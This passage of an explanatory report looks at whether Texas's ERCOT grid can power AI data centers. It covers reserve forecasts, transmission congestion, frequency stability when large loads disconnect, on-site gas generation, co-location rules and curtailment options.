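| SemiAnalysis | United States | Peak demand plus reserves | Headroom negative by 2027 |
| RAND | United States | New supply by 2030, after discounts | 82 GW |
| NERC, winter 2025–26 | ERCOT | Normal cold | 36% margin |
| NERC, winter 2025–26 | ERCOT | Extreme cold | 14.9 GW short |
| NERC, long-term | ERCOT | Next five years, with 45 GW of new large loads by 2030 | High risk |

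All five results can be true together. For AI developers in Texas, the long-term assessment matters most, because a site that joins the grid in 2029 will face the conditions of that year. A federal study reported by EnergyCapitalHTX similarly found that ERCOT would face a shortfall by 2030, particularly in winter, even if the country kept its older coal and oil plants open.

NERC warned areas of the Midwest, Southeast and New England about pipeline and transmission limits in its latest winter assessment, from November 2026, according to *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* (Walton, 2026).

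### Is delivery the real obstacle?

The Works in Progress essay argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers and that the problem is getting it to them. It says markets already show investors which plants to build, but slow interconnection queues stop them from building. The essay proposes auctioning places in a faster queue. It also points out that grids are built to meet demand in a few peak hours a year, so 42% of ERCOT's capacity went unused half the time in 2024.

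RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) supports part of this argument at the national level. It estimates that better interconnection rules could release 65 to 130 GW by 2030, more than any other group of reforms it studied. But Texas has less to gain because it already uses connect and manage, which the essay recommends to other grids. Idle capacity is also of little use to a data center that needs firm power when supply is tightest. The essay itself notes that ERCOT expects supply to fall short of demand in summer 2028, which is a problem of generation as well as delivery.

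Delivering power within Texas is still difficult. The coal and gas plants that have closed since 2018 were near the big cities, while the best sites for wind and solar are far away. Planners call the sum of the price gaps across full lines "congestion rent". The list below gives ERCOT's projected rent at four bottlenecks, in millions of dollars a year. The "all" columns include large loads with officer letters or signed agreements, and the "signed" columns include only those with signed agreements.

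| Bottleneck | 2027, all | 2027, signed | 2030, all | 2030, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exports from West Texas | 130 | 245 | 147 | 209 |
| North Texas to Houston | 26 | 48 | 60 | 141 |
| Exports from the Panhandle | 19 | 12 | 72 | 45 |
| Houdini to W. A. Parish line | 155 | 150 | 5 | 22 |

The lines out of West Texas are less congested when ERCOT includes more large loads, probably because new data centers and oilfield equipment there use wind and solar power that would otherwise have to travel east. Building a data center in West Texas can therefore reduce congestion on those lines when it is windy.

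On a still night the flow reverses, and the same data center needs power from elsewhere. In its summer assessment, NERC warned of strain in western ERCOT when high demand coincides with low wind and solar output and congested transmission lines.

Texas plans to solve this with 765-kilovolt (kV) lines, its first new voltage class in more than 60 years. At the same current, a 765 kV line can carry more than twice as much power as the 345 kV lines that now form the backbone of the grid. In April 2025 the PUCT approved three 765 kV routes into the Permian Basin, the oil region of West Texas, and ERCOT expects them to enter service in 2031. ERCOT's board endorsed the rest of the 765 kV network in December 2025. ERCOT has also studied a further line, about 130 miles long, that would bring another 2,500 MW into Central Texas, enough for two large AI campuses.

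These lines will arrive too late for developers who hoped to start in 2028. That supports the conclusion by Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues that new long-distance lines are "simply too slow" for the AI buildout. Companies plan to complete about $30 billion of transmission projects in Texas between 2026 and the end of 2031, and some will help sooner.

Until then, much depends on the exact site. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) compared 22 US sites and ranked two in Texas among the top three: the Stargate campus and Pantex, a federal nuclear weapons plant near Amarillo. RAND gave particular weight to reusing existing infrastructure.

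### When a gigawatt of demand disappears

A grid must also stay stable when supply or demand changes suddenly. Generators in Texas turn in step to produce current that alternates 60 times a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). If a large data center disconnects, the generators briefly produce more power than customers use. The extra energy speeds them up, which raises the frequency. If it rises too far, power plants shut down to avoid damage, which can leave the grid short of power.

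In the first moments, before control systems respond, the speed of the change is approximately:

rate of change = 60 Hz × lost demand ÷ (2 × energy stored in the spinning machines)

If a grid's spinning machines store 200 gigawatt-seconds of energy, losing 1 GW of demand raises the frequency by 0.15 Hz per second. On a grid with five times as much stored energy, the same loss raises it by 0.03 Hz per second, so operators have far more time to correct it. The eastern grid is much larger than ERCOT, and ERCOT's few direct-current ties don't let it benefit from its neighbors' spinning machines. Solar farms and most batteries don't help much either, because they have no heavy rotating parts that run in step with the grid.

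A brief voltage dip can disconnect several data centers at once. When lightning strikes a power line, voltage drops across the surrounding area for a fraction of a second. Data centers there may switch to backup power to protect their chips, which removes their demand from the grid. In July 2024, a disturbance in Northern Virginia disconnected 60 data centers together, leaving a 1,500 MW surplus that required operators to make emergency adjustments, according to TechRepublic.

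In Texas, a loss of that size would equal 1.6% of demand at the July 2026 peak and almost 3% at that month's lowest point, which ERCOT (2026) put at 51.4 GW. A single frontier campus may soon be as large as all 60 of those data centers combined, so the danger grows with both the size of each site and the number of sites in one area.

Billo listed this as one of three risks ERCOT was trying to reduce in April 2026. A proposed "ride-through" rule would require large electronic loads to stay connected during ordinary disturbances, as power plants must. A technical committee had endorsed it, and ERCOT was aiming for a board vote in June.

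Rapid swings in demand are another risk. During training, thousands of chips calculate at the same time and then pause to exchange results, so their power use can repeatedly rise and fall together. If a 1 GW site drops by 30% at each pause, the grid must absorb a 300 MW swing. If the swings match the natural frequency at which generators oscillate against each other or a turbine shaft twists, the oscillations can grow and damage equipment. A small grid has fewer machines to share the strain, though plants close to the site are at risk on any grid. ERCOT was drafting limits on these oscillations, and developers can smooth the swings with batteries or software.

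ERCOT's third concern was that it can't yet predict these effects well. The computer models that developers supply have proved inaccurate, and most of the first ones submitted for Batch Zero failed review. Texas A&M University had produced a better model of cryptocurrency mines by April and was still working on one for data centers. Until ERCOT has reliable models, it may have to either set cautious limits on large sites or accept risks it can't measure.

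Some of the physical remedies are also a few years away. ERCOT plans to install six synchronous condensers in West Texas by 2027. These are large spinning machines that generate no electricity but steady the voltage and add stored energy. Batteries with special controls can provide some of the same support, but none were operating in ERCOT in April 2026. Texas now requires these controls on new batteries whose owners signed connection agreements on or after April 1, 2026. Projects usually take 30 to 35 months to go from agreement to operation, so the first batteries under this rule would start up in late 2028.

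## Can AI developers get around the grid's limits?

AI developers can open large sites in Texas without waiting for firm grid power, and several are building their own gas plants to do so. "Behind-the-meter" power is electricity that a customer generates on its own side of the grid connection. Some of these sites have no connection to ERCOT, while others draw a limited amount of power from it. Texas has also approved rules that will let data centers connect early if they accept temporary cuts in their grid power.

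### The case for on-site power

In December 2025, SemiAnalysis wrote that every major AI cluster outside Elon Musk's companies ran on grid power. Six months later, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at the same firm forecast that behind-the-meter power would supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028.

Developers choose on-site power mainly for speed. They want most of their on-site plants to start in 2027 or 2028, while grid connections often slip toward 2030. On-site power also gives owners more control over the schedule. A utility may promise 500 MW for 2027, then move the date to 2029 without paying a penalty.

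AI companies have also become more tolerant of outages. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts the average availability of US grid power at 99.93%, or about six hours a year without power. Meta designs many of its AI data centers for 99%, or about 88 hours of downtime a year, and installs no backup generators there. A private plant would need many spare machines to match the grid's availability, so a lower target makes the plant much cheaper.

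Building a private power plant to open sooner makes financial sense even at lower revenue estimates. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a private plant for 1 GW of computing costs about $5 billion and that the computing can bring in $100 billion a year, enough to match the plant's cost in about 20 days. BNEF's estimate of AI revenue implies only about $21 billion a year, and Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* gives $10–12 billion, apparently also per year. At those rates, revenue would take three to six months to match the plant's cost. Much of the revenue has to pay for chips, but a developer that opens a year earlier can still afford expensive power.

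SemiAnalysis sells the models behind its forecasts, and its marketing of the *Energy Model* to utilities and data-center companies describes on-site generation as the fastest-growing solution. However, its count of working plants agrees with a separate count by Cleanview. Cleanview checked permits and satellite images for *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants*, which found that developers had built 2 GW of behind-the-meter data centers in 18 months, with 3 GW expected by the end of 2026, the same figure that Holbrook and colleagues give.

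The forecast for 2028 is much less certain. If US data-center construction grows steadily toward SemiAnalysis's 2030 forecast, half of the 2028 total would be about 21 GW. Cleanview expects developers to add between 2 GW and 10 GW behind the meter in 2027, depending on delays. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of firm equipment orders, so a jump to 21 GW is possible. But many of those generators still need permits, a gas supply and installers.

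### What can hold up a private power plant?

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that many leading developers plan behind-the-meter sites above 5 GW in Texas, where on-site gas is easier to permit, but that only a few of these campuses show credible development. The investment firm Generate Capital says Pacifico Energy has an air permit for up to 7.65 GW of gas generation in ERCOT. Another giant project, Fermi America's Project Matador near Amarillo, still had no tenant when Cleanview examined it, and satellite images had shown no noticeable construction for months.

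Texas can approve some power plants quickly. Holbrook and colleagues found a 560 MW fuel-cell project that paid a $900 fee and received its air permit in 26 days. Fuel cells make electricity without burning gas, so they emit little nitrogen oxide, a pollutant that often decides which permit a plant needs.

Engines and turbines are harder to permit because federal thresholds apply in every state. A typical gas plant that could emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year needs a full federal-standard review, and regulators have up to a year to decide once the application is complete. A 250 MW plant with good pollution controls emits about 241 tons if it runs all year. At the same rate, a 5 GW plant would emit more than 4,800 tons. Around Dallas and Houston, where the air fails a federal standard, the threshold is 25 tons, and the same kind of plant would reach it at about 26 MW. This may be one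 reason developers are putting the largest off-grid sites in rural counties.

Gas supply also favors Texas. A pipeline that stays within the state needs approval from the Texas Railroad Commission but not from FERC, so some data-center developers build their own. In New Mexico, the pipeline for an OpenAI–Oracle campus needs a federal order and missed its August 2026 start date. But in Texas, the owner of a private branch line that serves only its own site can't force landowners to sell access, and one refusal can change the route. Developers also need to contract for enough gas. The Nexus Hubbard campus has applied for an air permit for 5,230 MW of generation but has contracted for enough gas for about 750 MW.

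Manufacturers of large turbines have sold their production slots past 2030. Developers have turned to piston engines, fuel cells and turbines derived from jet engines, which they can get sooner. But engines need electricians, who are already scarce on data-center sites.

An off-grid plant must also keep its own power supply stable. xAI added 150 MW of batteries at its first Memphis site after it had trouble matching turbine output to the swings in its chips' power use. Short circuits are another problem. An engine or turbine can supply five to ten times its normal current during one, which trips the circuit breakers. Batteries and fuel cells can supply at most about twice their normal current, so a site that relies on them needs extra equipment to detect the short circuit.

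Most developers therefore treat on-site power as a stopgap until they can connect to the grid. Works in Progress calls off-grid generation "a temporary solution" because grid power is more reliable and, on average, cheaper.

### How Texas lets sites connect with less firm power

According to the American Public Power Association, a site with no grid connection generally falls outside ERCOT's interconnection process, though it may have to register with the PUCT. The site still needs a state air permit, so the pause in permit reviews that followed the governor's audit order could delay it too.

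Developers who want some grid power have three main options:

| Option | Source of power | Main condition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share a site with an existing plant | A plant that ran before September 2025 | State review; plant must serve the grid in emergencies | Two approvals by May 2026 |
| Bring new generation | A new plant plus limited grid power | Site must stay within its withdrawal limit | Rules in force since July 11, 2026 |
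| Accept curtailment | The grid | ERCOT may reduce consumption when lines are full | Awaiting new software |

#### Sharing a site with an existing plant

An existing plant has the transmission lines that a data center would otherwise wait for. ERCOT's Moorty lists this as an attraction, along with lower grid charges. Texas bases a large customer's transmission charges on its net consumption during four peak intervals each summer. A site that takes nothing from the grid at those times can save more than $50,000 per megawatt each year. That saving may not last, because Senate Bill 6 requires the PUCT to reconsider the method by the end of 2026.

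Power that a plant supplies directly to a data center is no longer available to the rest of the grid. Senate Bill 6 therefore requires ERCOT to study these arrangements and the PUCT to review them. In May 2026 the PUCT approved a 760 MW data center beside a 1,099 MW gas plant in Freestone County. With both at full power, 339 MW would be left for other customers.

According to Holbrook and colleagues, both arrangements approved by that date set a 30-minute deadline once ERCOT issues an order. In that time, the data center must cut its consumption or switch to backup power, and the plant must return its full output to the grid. The data center can therefore lose its main power source during a shortage, when backup fuel may also be hard to get.

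Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues count about 2.9 GW of announced projects of this kind in ERCOT. The largest, a 1.2 GW Amazon site beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant, will not reach full size until 2032.

#### Bringing new generation

A data center that builds a new plant avoids this review. Vegas told state senators that a generator coming online now with a data center would not face the same conditions. ERCOT instead sets a withdrawal limit, which caps the power the site may draw from the grid regardless of how much it generates. The site can then run as much computing as that limit and its own plant can support.

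ERCOT's public guide says that projects can connect faster if they "bring their own generation". Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that ERCOT has also said explicitly that this does not speed up interconnection. Both can be true because a site with its own generation goes through the same Batch Zero study but can run more computing when the study ends. The four-building campus in the earlier example could not open in 2028 because its 100 MW allocation was too small for a 250 MW building. With another 150 MW from its own plant, the first building could open that year.

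The new plant can also cause a delay. The law firm Beatty Wozniak (2026) warns that this option is "not an ERCOT bypass" because new generators must still meet the rules for connecting power plants, a process that usually takes years.

### What happens when a generator fails?

A data center that uses 1,000 MW but can withdraw no more than 100 MW from the grid could install ten 100 MW generators. In normal operation, each would produce 90 MW, and the grid would supply the remaining 100 MW.

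If one generator stops, the grid immediately fills the gap and the site's withdrawal jumps to 190 MW, which breaks the limit. The site must reduce computing by 90 MW or draw on batteries while the other nine generators rise to full output. After that it can run normally again. Larger failures force it to keep some computing off:

| Failure | On-site power (MW) | Grid limit (MW) | Computing lost (MW) |
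|---|---|---|---|
| One generator | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Two generators | 800 | 100 | 100 |
| A transformer shared by five generators | 500 | 100 | 400 |
| The gas supply | 0 | 100 | 900 |

Rhodes and Weber explain that the site must show it can stay within its limit after its largest internal failure. That failure may be the loss of one generator if each has its own connection, or of five if they share a transformer. A site's generating capacity is therefore a poor guide to how much computing it can support. In *Cracking ERCOT's Co-Location Code*, Sharma Frank (2026) warns that a 1,200 MW generator might support only 500 MW of load.

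Spare generators and separate transformers reduce the risk but add cost. They don't help if the gas supply fails, which is most likely in extreme cold, when ERCOT is also short of power. A site can prepare for that by storing fuel or planning to shut down most of its computing.

### Can data centers accept curtailment instead?

A third kind of connection needs no on-site plant. The data center connects at its full requested size, with part of its power firm and the rest subject to curtailment. If a nearby line reaches its limit, ERCOT might tell a 150 MW site to drop to 100 MW. As companies complete new lines, more of the site's power becomes firm. ERCOT can't offer this yet. Its *PUCT Report* (2026) estimates that the software for this will take 8 to 12 months and gives the project a 2027 priority.

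Duke University's *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025) is the best-known estimate of what flexibility could achieve. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the study found that US grids could take roughly 100 GW of new demand without new plants or lines if large customers sometimes used less power. It puts ERCOT's share at about 10 GW if the new customers give up 0.5% of their annual consumption, equivalent to 44 hours at full power.

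That 10 GW exceeds BNEF's forecast of all data-center growth in ERCOT through 2030, but it is only about 5% of the demand eligible for Batch Zero in July. The study compares demand with supply across a whole grid, so it can't show whether the lines to a particular campus have spare capacity.

Rhodes and Weber object that curtailing a customer costs far more than curtailing a power plant. A curtailed wind farm loses the revenue from its electricity, often tens of dollars per MWh, while a curtailed data center loses the value of its computing. They cite research in which some ERCOT customers valued lost power at about $667,000 per MWh, more than 130 times the market's price cap.

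BNEF's revenue estimate for AI works out to about $2,400 per MWh. At that rate, a 1 GW site would lose about $105 million in revenue if it gave up 0.5% of a year's computing, and $21 billion if it waited a year for firm power. The objection is a good reason not to accept curtailment permanently, but a weak reason to leave a finished data center idle until the last power line is ready.

Developers may worry more about not knowing how much curtailment to expect. A congested transmission line near the site could restrict its power for far more than 44 hours a year, and customers would notice. The Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *Out of Thin Air* argues that slower AI services on a few very hot days would be worth accepting. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues agree that flexibility could release tens of gigawatts nationally, but they expect commercial and regulatory obstacles to slow this.

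### Will power limit US AI?

Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power is "less of a bottleneck than you think". If that is right, AI companies that can pay for alternatives to the grid could build in Texas even if the grid there is slow.

The sites of Stargate, the data-center program led by OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, fit this view. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists seven sites. All three in Texas use or plan to use on-site power, compared with only one of the four elsewhere. Epoch AI thinks on-site gas will probably save the program time but raise its costs. Texas therefore seems to attract these projects partly because it is a good place to avoid relying on the grid.

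Epoch AI has also illustrated how a developer could split a 10 GW training run among a dozen sites, so that each site could use whatever power is available locally. It expects developers to build individual sites of several gigawatts first.

Horton (2026) writes in *AI is going to run out of power* that US AI data centers could grow from 5 GW in 2025 to 50 GW in 2030. At the same pace, they would reach 500 GW by 2035 and use more electricity than all US customers buy today. Gas engines on private sites may be enough for the next few years but not for demand on that scale.

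### What AI developers say and where they build

AI companies often say that they need more power. In a July 2025 paper, Anthropic estimated that the US AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028 and said the country's energy system "isn't equipped for such rapid growth". Works in Progress reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told Congress that energy would limit the abundance of AI, and that Mark Zuckerberg said Meta would build larger training clusters if it could get the energy. These companies benefit if governments make it easier to build power plants and power lines, and none of them gives a reason for choosing Texas in these remarks.

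Microsoft said it chose Atlanta for a site because of the city's resilient utility power, which let it do without on-site generation for its AI chips.

Developers' spending in Texas is better evidence than their statements. In September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues reported that OpenAI was about to start operating an off-grid campus with more than 500 gas engines in Shackelford County, about a year after construction began. The engines can generate a little over 2.1 GW in total, and Epoch AI estimates that the finished campus will need about 2 GW, so it may have few spare engines at full load.

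Anthropic's main Texas campus will have more than 1.5 GW of off-grid generation, and Google is installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines in Armstrong County. Meta is building its El Paso site around dedicated gas generation. El Paso is on the western grid, so Meta's choice may reflect the appeal of Texas gas, but it is not evidence about delays in ERCOT.

#### Why did OpenAI drop the Abilene expansion?

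The Stargate campus at Abilene uses both on-site gas and grid power, including local wind. A December 2025 Financial Times report, quoted by a reader of Cleanview, said the site would have ten gas turbines totaling 361 MW. That is about 30% of the 1.2 GW planned for its eight buildings, so the campus needs the grid for most of its power.

OpenAI had planned to expand the site to 2.1 GW but dropped the plan by April 2026. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI decided to put the capacity in other locations but doesn't explain why OpenAI preferred them.

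Grid limits are a plausible reason OpenAI gave up its 900 MW expansion at Abilene. People involved in the project told The Information that ERCOT could supply only eight buildings until new transmission lines were ready, which would take several years. But Microsoft has since partnered with the site's developer, Crusoe, on an adjacent project of the same size, so it evidently expects to find power there. Microsoft has leased other data centers with on-site generation from companies including Crusoe, and may plan to do the same at Abilene. The grid could therefore have contributed to OpenAI's decision without making the expansion impossible.
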